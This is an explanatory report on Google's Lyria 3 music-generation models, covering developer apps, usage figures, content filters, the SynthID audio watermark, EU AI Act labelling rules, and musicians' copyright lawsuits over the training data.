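The music needs more testing than the code. The maker of the holiday video app could run twenty of her usual prompts through both models and compare the lengths, the singing and how often she would keep the song. The forty songs would cost $3.20 at $0.08 each. It makes sense to do this before Google announces a shutdown, because she can compare the models only while Pro is still available.

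She should also store the model ID in a setting outside the code. If Lyria 3.5 is worse for her videos, she can switch back to Pro without releasing a new version of the app. She could also switch quickly if Google withdrew either model.

Her Clip drafts may become less useful after the move to Lyria 3.5, because Clip belongs to the older Lyria 3 family. A singer or arrangement that sounds right in the clip may come out differently in Lyria 3.5, so for important songs she may prefer to draft on Lyria 3.5 and pay the extra four cents.

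## What developers built with it

Developers have mostly used Lyria 3 to add music to videos, games and design tools. The evidence comes from demo apps that Google built for the launch, products from other companies, and projects by individual developers. These examples show what people can build with the model, but reveal little about how many people use the results.

### Google's video soundtrack demo

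One of Google's demos adds background music to a video. The Lyria 3 models can't take video as input, so Google paired them with Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that can. The app works in four steps:

1. The user uploads a video.
2. Gemini 3 Flash analyses the video and writes a prompt for suitable music.
3. Lyria composes an instrumental from the prompt.
4. The app plays the music with the video.

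Suppose a family runs into the sea halfway through a 48-second holiday video. Gemini might write a prompt like this one (an invented example):

```text
Instrumental only, no vocals. A carefree 48-second acoustic
pop track at 100 BPM.
[0:00 - 0:24] Solo ukulele, quiet.
[0:24 - 0:48] Full band with hand claps, loud.
```

An instrumental is a sensible choice here, because singing would compete with the voices in the video.

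Lyria gets its timing only from the prompt, not from the video, so the music can miss the action even though Google calls the result "synchronized". Gemini may put the family's arrival at the sea a second or two too early. Lyria may bring the band in late even when the prompt is right. It may also return a track of the wrong length, as Lyria 3.5 did when Sonilo requested 54 seconds and got 64.

In a harder test, Scenario asked Lyria 3.5 for a two-minute trailer cue with one second of silence, then a single loud impact at 0:41. The track was six seconds too long. If the music ran 5% slow throughout, the impact would come about two seconds late. If all the extra time was at the end, the impact would be on time. Scenario does not report which happened, and advises users to listen for the impact and trim the track in an editor.

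An app can correct one mistimed moment by itself. If the band enters at 26 seconds instead of 24, the app can skip the first two seconds of music, and if it enters at 22, the app can start the music two seconds into the video. Matching a second moment would mean cutting or stretching the music. For a holiday video, lining up one moment and fading out at the end is probably enough.

### An alarm clock that sings

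Google's alarm clock demo wakes its user with a new song each morning. The lyrics cover the weather, the time and date, and the user's location and calendar events.

The app has to collect the forecast and calendar entries for the prompt and request the song before the alarm is due, since generation takes time. A song made the night before might contain an old forecast, so the app could request it about ten minutes early, with an ordinary alarm sound as a backup in case the song doesn't arrive in time.

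Clip's 30 seconds are long enough for a short summary of about six lines, if each line takes five seconds as in the holiday song from the earlier example prompt. A clip every morning would cost $14.60 a year. The app should show the appointments on screen too, because "nine fifteen" can easily sound like "nine fifty" when sung. Since the prompt contains someone's calendar, the developer may want to turn off Google's default storage of requests.

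### Google's other examples

Google's announcement links to two more demos, Lyria Studio and Lyria Rhythm, but doesn't describe either of them.

Google's *Welcome to the Gemini API Cookbook*, the index to its collection of sample programs, includes an introductory Lyria 3 notebook that covers generating 30-second clips, full songs and music from images. The index presents the notebook as a lesson in using the model, and none of the complete applications it highlights is a music app.

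At AI Engineer's European conference in April, a Google DeepMind speaker demonstrated Gemini's audio models and finished by combining live conversation with music generation, according to a summary of the talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

### Video and design tools

The marketing platform Typeface offers a feature much like Google's video demo. Its Video Agent, which makes and edits marketing videos, can generate a soundtrack with "Google's Lyria model" based on the video's duration and "vibe". Typeface does not name the version. It announced the feature on 8 July 2026 in a summary of its June updates, according to PPC Land's *Typeface limits new ad resizing tool to waitlist as demand builds* (2026). The feature appeared to be available immediately, while Typeface's new ad resizing tool had a waitlist.

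Two other features of Video Agent could make the music harder to fit. Typeface sets no maximum length for generated videos, but Lyria's songs are limited to about three minutes, so a longer video needs a loop or several tracks. Users can also replace or retime a single scene without changing the rest. If that moves a cut, the soundtrack may no longer match, and requesting a new one produces different music. Typeface does not explain how it handles either case.

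Creative Fabrica, a marketplace for design and craft materials, announced in its press release *Experience the Future of Sound* that its Studio AI can generate songs of up to three minutes with Lyria 3. Users can upload a design or a video and receive a "synchronized soundtrack". Creative Fabrica presumably converts the video first, as Google's demo does, and would then have the same timing problems.

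The design platform Grida has a tool, *Generate music*, that offers both Clip and Pro. Grida promises that Pro will follow timestamps "beat for beat", but testers have found Lyria less precise than that. Grida estimates that Clip takes 10 to 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds given in the third-party guide mentioned earlier.

Artlist and Freepik, which supply video makers and designers, were using Lyria 3 by 7 April, when Gupta and Miyara quoted both in Google Cloud's announcement. Carlos Perez of Freepik said the model made music generation "far more predictable" and reduced the number of attempts needed. He gave no figures, and Google chose the quotation to promote its product. Artlist's praise was equally general.

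### Game music and creative platforms

Scenario, a platform for generating images, audio and other media, offers Clip, Pro and Lyria 3.5 alongside Lyria 2. A game developer can generate a picture of a moonlit forest there, then use it as a reference for the forest's music. Scenario recommends Clip for menu music and short sound cues, and Lyria 3.5 for level themes.

Platforms can add their own restrictions. Scenario limits prompts to 5,000 characters, far below Google's limit, and returns Lyria 3.5 songs only as MP3s, although Google's API can also return WAV.

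Layer, another creative platform, also lists Lyria 3 on an undated page. Layer's marketing copy there claims "richer vocal performance" than Lyria 2, although Lyria 2 cannot generate vocals.

Games often need music that changes with the action, for example from exploration to combat. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to Clip, suggests generating variations from the same prompt, but these can clash when the game fades between them if their keys or tempos differ. Scenario instead suggests generating a single track that builds from a quiet introduction to a busier middle and cutting it into parts. The parts are more likely to fit together because they come from the same recording.

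### Model marketplaces

OpenRouter listed Clip and Pro on 30 March 2026, five days after Google released them. Developers who already use OpenRouter for language models can add music without opening an account with Google. But Google is the only provider of either model on OpenRouter, so OpenRouter cannot send requests to another provider when Google's service fails.

OpenRouter showed 34% uptime for Pro in one reading from late 2026 and 36% in another, compared with about 96% for Clip. It does not give a cause. OpenRouter's customers may share a quota for Pro and often exhaust it, in which case a developer with her own Google key might have no trouble. Or Pro itself may be unreliable. Sending test requests over several days through the service she plans to use would help a developer judge whether Pro is reliable enough.

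Replicate's *google/lyria-3* is another marketplace listing. The name is misleading because that page offers Clip, and Pro has its own page.

### Projects by individual developers

A desktop program called Lyria Studio, apparently unrelated to Google's demo of the same name, streams instrumental music from Lyria RealTime and generates vocal clips with Lyria 3 Pro. Users connect on-screen boxes to choose which prompts feed the instruments and which feed the vocals. They then arrange the recordings on a timeline, adjust volume and pitch, and export the song.

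The vocals and instruments are separate recordings, so the user can keep a good vocal and replace the instruments. The user still has to make the two fit, because different models produce them.

If macOS reports that the app is damaged, its developer tells users to run a command that removes the system's quarantine mark from the downloaded file. This is common with small projects whose software Apple has not checked, but users should run the command only if they trust the source.

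GitHub, the code-sharing site, has a page of projects that developers have tagged "lyria-3". In one, updated in May 2026, the user points a light at a camera and gets a matching track. Another, a web app, makes music from text, images and lyrics through Vertex AI. A third lets users create images, video and music in a visual editor. The page lists only a handful of projects, but many developers never add tags and companies usually keep their code private.

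*Gemini Live API & Lyria 3* (Amos G., 2026), a tutorial for the communications software company Stream, shows how to request music by voice during a phone or video call. Lyria 3 returns only finished tracks, so the caller has to wait, although Amos G. describes the music as generated in real time. The AI agent on the call could talk in the meantime.

Developers asking for help on Google's forum have described projects including background music for YouTube and an ambient music tool for business clients.

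### Common complaints

The forum complaints are mainly about quota errors on the first request, permission errors on paid accounts, and the failures in late May. People who need help are more likely to post than people whose apps work, so these threads cannot show how common the problems are.

Complaints about the music itself are usually about length, timing and the lack of follow-up edits, although most of Scenario's Lyria 3.5 songs came close to the requested length. Scenario finds the model less reliable for regional and niche styles than for pop, jazz, classical and electronic music. An app that makes local folk music therefore needs more testing than one that makes pop jingles, ideally by people who know the style.

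### Which uses suit Clip and which suit Pro

Clip suits short pieces whose exact length doesn't matter, while Pro, like its successor Lyria 3.5, suits songs that need to develop.

| Use | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social media video under 30 seconds | Clip | The app can trim or fade the music |
| Menu music or another background loop | Clip | A short section can repeat |
| Sung morning summary | Clip | Six lines are enough for the main news |
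| Birthday song or jingle with several verses | Pro or Lyria 3.5 | The lyrics need more than 30 seconds |
| Soundtrack for a one-minute video | Pro or Lyria 3.5 | One track can cover the whole video |
| Music that responds to a player or caller | Lyria RealTime | The music can change while it plays |

Clips can start and stop abruptly, so it is safer to cut a loop from the middle. At 96 BPM, eight bars last exactly 20 seconds, which leaves ten seconds of the 30-second clip to discard. Clip is poorly suited to very short sounds, such as a two-second chime when a player wins a prize, because the developer has to discard the other 28 seconds.

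### How many people use it

Google has not published how many developers use Lyria 3 or how many songs they have made through the API, and Typeface has not said how many customers use its music feature. The only public figures are small ones from marketplaces.

Replicate has counted 38,300 runs of Clip, up from 31,800 earlier. An undated count for Pro was 4,900. At Google's prices, the Clip runs would cost about $1,500 and the Pro runs about $400. Clip may be ahead because it is cheaper and people use it for drafts. Its page name probably helps too, since anyone looking for "Lyria 3" on Replicate will find Clip.

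OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, which makes it hard to tell how much music an app made. In one reading, aUdio sent the most traffic to Clip, at 2.38 million tokens. In another, customers paid an average of $996 per million output tokens for Clip, which works out to about 40 output tokens per four-cent clip. If all of aUdio's tokens were output, it would have made roughly 59,000 clips. The true number is probably much lower because the total likely includes prompts, which are often longer than 40 tokens.

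The other apps on OpenRouter's list include the job-search tool career-ops and SillyTavern, a chat program popular for role-play. SillyTavern users may want music for their stories, but music has no obvious use in a job-search tool. Some of this traffic may come from people trying out models or choosing Clip by mistake.

These counts exclude everyone who uses Google's API directly, which probably includes large customers such as Artlist. They show that people outside Google use the models, but not whether Lyria 3 has become popular with developers.

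## Content filters and the SynthID watermark

Google filters Lyria prompts, checks finished songs against existing works, and adds an inaudible watermark called SynthID to every track. The filters can block a request. The watermark lets Google's detector identify the music later and helps developers comply with an EU rule on AI-generated audio that has applied in full since 2 December 2026.

### How Google checks a request

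Suppose a user of the holiday video app asks for "a beach song sung by ABBA". Google has not published the exact order of its checks, but a request probably goes through these steps:

1. Safety filters check the prompt.
2. An "artist intent check" looks for an attempt to imitate a particular artist.
3. If the prompt passes, Lyria generates the song.
4. A "recitation check" compares the song with existing works.
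5. Google returns the song with the watermark in the audio.

The ABBA request would probably fail at one of the first two steps, because Google blocks prompts that ask for a specific artist's voice. It also blocks requests for copyrighted lyrics. When a prompt is blocked, the app receives an error or a response without music.

Google Cloud names the two music checks but does not define them. It already listed both in August 2025, when its guide covered only instrumental music, so the artist check probably screens for more than requests for a singer's voice, and the recitation check for more than copied lyrics.

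In its March announcement, Google said the output check compares songs with "existing content". It has not said which works the check uses, whether it compares melodies or recordings, or how similar a song must be to fail. YouTube, which Google owns, has a system, Content ID, that compares uploads with rights holders' recordings, but Google has not said whether Lyria uses it. A song that passes could still resemble a work that Google did not check, so passing does not protect a developer from a copyright claim.

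Google also tries to make the model itself less likely to produce unwanted material. According to the Lyria 3 model card, Google filtered the training data, and specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break its safety rules. The card does not report how often they succeeded.

### Can a prompt name an artist?

Google's statements about artist names seem to conflict. In the developer guide, Google says it blocks requests for specific artists' voices. But the March announcement says that if a prompt names a creator, the model takes the name as "broad inspiration". A developer who names an artist in a prompt may therefore not know whether to expect an error or a song.

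Both statements can be true, because mentioning an artist is different from asking for that artist's voice. The table below shows what they suggest for different prompts.

| Prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "1970s pop with piano and close female harmonies" | A song |
| "A beach song inspired by ABBA" | A song with a loosely similar sound |
| "A beach song sung by ABBA" | Blocked |
| "Sing the words of Dancing Queen" | Blocked |

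The hidden prompt rewriter may help with the second case by replacing "ABBA" with a description like the one in the first row, but Google has not confirmed this. Results may also differ between products, because the model card lists safety filtering as a product-level measure. A prompt that works in the Gemini app could fail in the API.

Describing the sound gives more predictable results than naming an artist. If a user of the holiday app types a band's name, the app could ask what she likes about the band, then put "piano" or "close harmonies" in the prompt. The song won't sound exactly like the band, but Google says Lyria is not supposed to mimic artists.

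### When Google refuses a harmless prompt

Filters like these can block harmless prompts. A birthday song for a girl called Adele might look like a request to imitate the singer. A songwriter who pastes in her own published lyrics might trigger the copyright check, because Google cannot easily tell who owns them. These examples are hypothetical, and Google does not publish how often it refuses harmless Lyria prompts.

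A developer has reported this kind of problem with Veo 3.1, Google's video model, which also generates sound. *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* describes an unremarkable prompt that failed three times in a row. Each request finished without an error but returned no video. The message attributed the failure to the audio and mentioned safety filters, but didn't identify what to change. The complaint doesn't show that Lyria has the same problem, but such a vague message would make a Lyria prompt just as hard to fix.

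Some refusals have nothing to do with the prompt. M_U, whose requests to Pro all returned a permission error, suspected that an anti-abuse control had blocked the account or project. A developer can check for this kind of problem by sending a plain prompt such as "slow solo piano". If that fails too, the prompt filter is probably not the cause.

Even a low error rate matters to a large app. If Google wrongly refused 1% of prompts (an invented figure), 100 of every 10,000 requests would produce no song. The app should keep a refused prompt so that the user can edit it instead of starting again.

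### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that people cannot hear but software can detect. A common method starts with a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The watermarking program slightly raises the values in some cells and lowers them in others, following a secret pattern.

In a simple version, $x_i$ is the original value of cell $i$, measured from the average. The pattern $w_i$ is +1 or −1, and $a$ is the strength of the watermark. The marked value is

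$$y_i = x_i + a\,w_i$$

The change to any one cell is too small to notice, so the detector adds up the evidence from many cells:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells and $\sigma$ is how much their values normally vary. In unmarked music, cells match the pattern about as often as they clash with it, so the score $S$ averages 0 and usually stays between −2 and 2. In marked music, the average score is $a\sqrt{n}/\sigma$.

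Suppose the watermark's strength is 5% of the normal variation, and the detector reports a watermark when the score is above 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, unmarked music passes that threshold only about once in 30,000 tracks. The chance of finding a real watermark depends on how much music the detector has:

| Cells | Average score with a watermark | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 7% |
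| 10,000 | 5 | 84% |
| 40,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

Short excerpts are harder to identify than whole songs. A stronger watermark would help, but people might hear it. A lower detection threshold would also find more marked songs, but it would mistakenly flag more unmarked ones.

Editing can also make detection harder. Added noise increases the variation between cells, which lowers the score. Changing the speed moves the pattern, so a detector that doesn't allow for this will compare the wrong cells.

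### What Google has published about SynthID

SynthID follows the same broad approach. According to Google DeepMind, it converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, adds the watermark, and converts the result back into sound. The last step uses properties of audio to keep the watermark inaudible. Google has not published the pattern or the exact detection method, so the formulas above describe a textbook watermark, not SynthID itself.

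The watermark is part of the sound, so renaming the file or deleting its metadata does not remove it. Google DeepMind designed it to survive added noise, MP3 compression, and changes to the track's speed. According to an older Google DeepMind page, the detector checks different points in a recording, so it can find marked music that makes up only part of a file.

Google's descriptions give no detection rate or false alarm rate for music. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that uses SynthID, reports a high detection rate, few false alarms, and good resistance to cropping, but gives no figures. Its assessment is not independent, because it works with Google on the technology. KDnuggets' *SynthID*, an explainer from a data science website, warns that extreme changes can weaken detection.

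Independent researchers have mostly tested other audio watermarks, whose software they can run themselves. Those watermarks generally survive light editing and ordinary compression, but none survives every alteration, especially deliberate attempts to remove it. SynthID probably has similar limits.

A developer needs to know whether the watermark survives her own app's editing. The holiday app might fade the song, mix it with the family's voices, and compress the finished video. Google's list covers compression but not mixing with speech. She can check by uploading a few finished videos to Google's detector.

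### What a detector result can show

A positive result is strong evidence that an AI tool created or edited at least part of the audio. It no longer always points to Google's tools. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public detector also recognises content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and will soon add Apple. In Google's example, the detector labels a video as coming from Google AI, so it can apparently name the source in at least some cases.

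A file can test positive even if only part of it is AI-generated. The holiday app combines real footage with a Lyria soundtrack, so its videos should test positive for audio only. PPC Land reports that the Gemini app has given separate results for a video's sound and pictures since December 2025. Google said in its 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, that the tool would mark the specific segments of a recording that contain the watermark.

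A negative result says much less. The music may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or editing may have weakened the watermark. Suppose a radio station receives 100 songs: 60 by human musicians, 30 from an AI generator without SynthID, and 10 from Lyria. A perfect detector would flag the 10 Lyria songs. Of the 90 songs with a negative result, 30 would still be AI-generated, or one in three. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

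### Who can run the detector

Anyone can now check a song for SynthID, because Google opened its detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site, synthid.com, accepts images, video and audio (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). People can also upload a clip to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it.

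Developers cannot yet do the same for audio through a public API. In May, Google began testing a Content Detection API with partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). Later in the year, an apparent Google employee wrote on the developer forum that the API was still in private preview and worked only with images (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). The employee said text support was in development but did not mention audio.

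A platform that receives thousands of songs a day therefore has no practical way to check them all for SynthID. Identifying Lyria's output is easier for a developer who generates her own music, because she can record which files came from Lyria when she receives them.

### The EU's rule on marking AI music

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has two rules that matter for music. Providers of AI systems must mark the output so that software can identify it. Deployers, the Act's term for businesses and other professional users, must tell people when they publish a deep fake.

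Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers until 2 December to bring systems that were on the market before that date into compliance with the first, the marking rule. That deadline has passed, so the marking rule now applies to old and new systems.

The deadline changed little for Clip and Pro, because Google already watermarked all their music. It may matter more to developers. The holiday app's maker is probably a provider too, because the app generates music for users under its own name, even though the music comes from Google's model. If she launched the app in September, she had no grace period.

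The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a developer may rely on the model provider's mark instead of creating her own, if it meets the legal requirements. She remains responsible for showing that it does, so she should keep Google's documentation, test her finished videos, and tell users where they can check the audio.

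PPC Land writes that an inaudible watermark satisfies the provider's marking duty, but the European Commission also expects people who encounter the music to have a way to detect the mark. The watermark and detection method together must be effective, reliable, robust to editing, and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. Google opened its detector to the public eight weeks before the December deadline, which makes it much easier for developers to meet the detection requirement.

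The rule also covers text, and Lyria returns a song's lyrics separately from the music. In the forum thread on text watermarks, the person who gave the first official-looking answer wrote that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then checked with colleagues and wrote that it did. Neither answer mentions Lyria. The public has no tool for detecting the watermark in text from the API, so a developer whose app displays the lyrics may find it harder to show compliance for them than for the music.

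Providers can also follow a voluntary code of practice. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Providers who don't sign it have to show by other means that their marking and detection are good enough.

### Does AI music need a visible label?

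Ordinary background music probably does not need a visible label. The labelling rule covers deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A ukulele instrumental under a travel video is unlikely to deceive anyone that way. This is an interpretation, because the European Commission gives no example of ordinary background music.

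It is less clear whether songs with vocals count as deep fakes. The Commission interprets "existing" to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist, so an invented singer might count if the publisher presents her as a real performer.

In one example, the Commission treats AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as a deep fake that can qualify for a lighter rule for artistic works. Under that rule, the publisher still has to disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the music. A clear note beside the song title would probably be enough, but a sentence buried in the terms of use would not.

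| Use of the music | Label under the EU rule? |
|---|---|
| A family's private holiday video | No, because the rule exempts personal use |
| An instrumental in a company's travel video | Probably not |
| A song by an invented singer presented as real | Probably yes |
| A song released as art in an existing artist's recognisable style | Yes, in the lighter form |
| An advert that imitates a famous singer's voice | Yes, usually in the full form |

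The watermark cannot replace a label, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without using a tool. A travel company that publishes a deep fake made with Lyria must still add its own label, even though Google has already watermarked the audio.

Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

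Some platforms have their own disclosure systems. PPC Land reports that Apple Music introduced tags for AI-generated recordings and compositions in March 2026 and made labels and distributors responsible for adding them. Google added AI disclosures to its advertising products in July. These appear automatically for material made in Google's advertising tools, but an advertiser who uploads a Lyria song has to use the manual controls.

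## Training data, the musicians' lawsuit and who bears the risk

Google says it had the right to use the music it trained Lyria 3 on, but it won't say what that music was. A group of independent musicians is suing Google in Illinois over the training data, and in July a German court ruled against Suno, a rival music generator, in a related dispute. Neither case is against developers who use Clip or Pro, but a developer who is sued over a Lyria song probably can't count on Google to cover the cost.

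### What Google says about the training data

In its March post about Pro, Google said its right to use the training material came from its terms of service, its agreements with partners, and applicable law. The terms of service would cover recordings that musicians upload to YouTube themselves, and the partner agreements would presumably cover music from labels and distributors. "Applicable law" is vaguer and could include fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

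Google has not said how much of the music falls under each heading. The musicians suing it complain that it has not named any agreement or licence covering training data, according to the trade publication Complete Music Update. Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google declined to comment when journalists asked whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos.

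This secrecy is also a problem for developers. US copyright law forbids only copying, so a song that resembles an older one by chance does not infringe. But a developer accused of copying can't show that Lyria wasn't trained on the older song, because only Google knows what is in the training data.

### What the musicians allege

On 6 March 2026, the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon and ten other plaintiffs sued Google in federal court in Illinois. They want to represent other artists in the same position through a class action. All except Kogon had already sued the music generators Suno and Udio.

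The musicians argue that Google had less excuse than those start-ups. It owns YouTube and runs Content ID, whose database holds more than 50 million reference recordings and identifies their owners, so it could have asked for permission. They also say Google knew the legal risk. In 2023 it initially held back an earlier music model, MusicLM, over concerns that included the misappropriation of creative work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*.

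The musicians' central claim is that Google infringed their copyrights by copying recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria 3. They put the scale of the copying at "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music".

### Where the 44 million clips come from

The two numbers come from different Google research papers, neither about Lyria 3. The first paper describes MuLan, a model that matches music with written descriptions, and the second describes MusicLM, which generates music from text.

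| | MuLan (2022) | MusicLM (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | About 44 million | 5 million |
| Total length | Nearly 370,000 hours | 280,000 hours |
| Average clip | 30 seconds | 3 minutes 22 seconds |

The musicians took the number of clips from the first paper and the number of hours from the second. Adding the two papers' hours wouldn't give a reliable total either, because the same recordings may appear in both collections.

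The papers show that Google's researchers were training models on enormous music collections years before Lyria 3. According to the musicians, neither paper mentions a licence or consent. That makes it reasonable to suspect that Google trained Lyria 3 in a similar way, but the papers don't show that Google reused those collections or that the collections contained the plaintiffs' songs.

The musicians' description of the training process also fits the older models better than Lyria 3. They allege that Google trains a model to predict tokens, whereas Lyria 3 is a diffusion model. The difference may not matter much legally, since both methods require Google to copy the recordings first.

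### Google's reply

On 8 June, Google asked Judge Sunil Harjani to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The table below shows the main claims and Google's replies.

| Claim | What the musicians allege | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement in training | Google copied their songs to train Lyria 3 | YouTube's terms gave it a licence; five plaintiffs had not registered their works |
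| Removal of copyright information | Google stripped details such as the artist and title | The musicians don't say which details their files contained, or how the removal harmed them |
| Circumvention | Google bypassed technical protection on the recordings | It had no need to, because the musicians put the songs on YouTube |
| Responsibility for users' infringement | Google controls the service and profits from infringing songs | The musicians identify no infringing song |
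| False endorsement | Listeners will think the artists approved similar-sounding tracks | The musicians identify no confused listener and are not well known enough |
| False advertising | Google misleads customers about its training data, originality and filters | Nothing connects its statements to the musicians' lost income |
| Voiceprints | Google extracted measurements of their voices | The musicians identify no step that isolated anyone's voice |

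The musicians have not pointed to a Lyria song that infringes their work, which seriously weakens their claims about Lyria's users. On 25 March, the day Google released Clip and Pro to developers, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The musicians have not shown that Google encouraged anyone to make an infringing song.

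The central claim doesn't depend on Lyria producing an infringing song, because the alleged copying took place during training. Google calls the idea that Lyria learned from the plaintiffs' works an "unsupported hypothesis" and says their only evidence is that the songs were on YouTube at the time. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* criticises this argument because Google's secrecy prevents the musicians from finding out more. If the case survives Google's motion, the musicians can demand evidence about the training data, so the decision matters even though it won't settle who is right.

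### Does the YouTube licence cover AI training?

Google's main defence is the licence in YouTube's terms of service. Anyone who uploads a video gives YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, a worldwide, royalty-free right to use it, reproduce it and "prepare derivative works". Complete Music Update notes that Google did not rely on fair use in this motion, although it could later.

The musicians filed their response by 29 June. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they argue that the terms allow YouTube to use their music "in connection with the service", not to train a competing music generator. Google points to broader wording in the terms, which also covers the business of YouTube and its affiliates and, on Google's reading, could include almost anything the company sells.

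The musicians also dispute that they personally uploaded the songs, accepted the version of the terms that Google cites, or had authority to license the songs for every owner. A distributor may have delivered some of the songs under a separate contract, and a singer who uploads a co-written song may not be able to give away her co-writer's rights. These factual disputes may be the musicians' better argument for now, because a judge usually can't resolve them on a motion to dismiss.

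A win for Google on this point would not necessarily clear the rest of its training data. Labels and distributors negotiate their own agreements with YouTube, and Complete Music Update presumes that these give Google much narrower rights to use music for AI training. The standard terms also can't license music that Google obtained outside YouTube.

### Voiceprints and false endorsement

The voiceprint claim relies on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting data such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Law professor Matthew Kugler told Bloomberg Law that the claim could be valuable to the musicians because it might let them avoid the fair use defence, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*.

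The musicians argue that Google could not have trained Lyria to generate vocals without extracting computational representations of human voices. Google replies that a voiceprint must be able to identify a particular person. A model can learn how baritones usually sound without storing anything that identifies an individual singer. The musicians also allege that Google removed artists' names and cut the recordings into short pieces, which makes it harder for them to argue that Google kept a record of each voice.

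Judge Harjani has already rejected a similar argument. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a user claimed that X must have scanned his face because it created a digital code for each photo. The judge dismissed the claim because a code for a whole photo doesn't necessarily involve measuring anyone's face. Google argues that the same reasoning applies to voices in a recording.

The musicians' best evidence may be that the privacy notice for ProducerAI, Google's song-making tool, says its models may extract a voiceprint from a user's vocal recording. Google replies that the notice covers only recordings ProducerAI users upload. That is a fair reading, but the notice still shows that Google has music technology that can extract voiceprints. Google's other evidence, the lack of voiceprints in Magenta RealTime, is weak because that model works differently from Lyria 3.

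The endorsement claim looks even weaker. To win, the musicians would have to show that listeners are likely to think they approved a Lyria song. Google says they are too little known for that, and they have not presented a song that anyone confused with theirs.

A suit against Suno over artists' voiceprints and likenesses has survived this stage. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported on 30 November that a judge had refused to dismiss it. The Chicks and 15 others have joined that case. Its facts may differ, and the decision does not bind Judge Harjani.

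There is no reported ruling on Google's own motion. On 29 August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case, *Kogon v. Google*, under Judge Harjani without marking it as dismissed.

### The Munich ruling against Suno

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers, sued Suno in January 2025. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno did not dispute that it had trained its model on them.

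The court found three kinds of infringement, according to the law firm CMS and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*:

- **Training:** Suno copied the songs to train its model, partly by "stream-ripping", which means saving music from a streaming service as a file.
- **Storage:** The model had memorised the songs, so Suno was keeping copies of them inside it.
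- **Output:** Relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce the songs, and Suno made the results available to users.

Suno argued that US fair use protected its training, which took place in the United States, and that the German court had no power to decide the question. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court applied US law itself and rejected the fair use defence for a model whose output reproduces its training data. The court also found that the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows some automated copying for analysis, did not apply.

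The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training, stop storing them in the model, and stop offering that model in Germany. Suno also has to disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has not yet set.

Suno may not have to comply with the ruling yet. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that the judgment was not yet enforceable. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reported that Suno could appeal, but there is no clear public confirmation that it has. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), a Munich appeal court is already considering GEMA's similar case against OpenAI, and its decision could affect how much of the Suno ruling stands.

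### What the ruling could mean for Lyria

If higher courts uphold the ruling, a company could not avoid German copyright law just by training its model abroad. A rights holder could test any music model available in Germany by entering simple prompts and comparing the results with songs it owns. The ruling would matter more for models that reproduce recognisable songs than for those that produce only loosely similar music.

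Google's position differs from Suno's in several ways.

| Question | Suno in Munich | Google in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company train on the songs? | Yes, undisputed | The musicians allege it, but Google has not confirmed it |
| Does the model reproduce them? | Yes, the court found | The musicians have identified no example |
| How did it get the recordings? | Partly by stream-ripping, the court found | From YouTube, the musicians allege |
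| What is its main defence? | Fair use and exceptions in copyright law | A licence in YouTube's terms |

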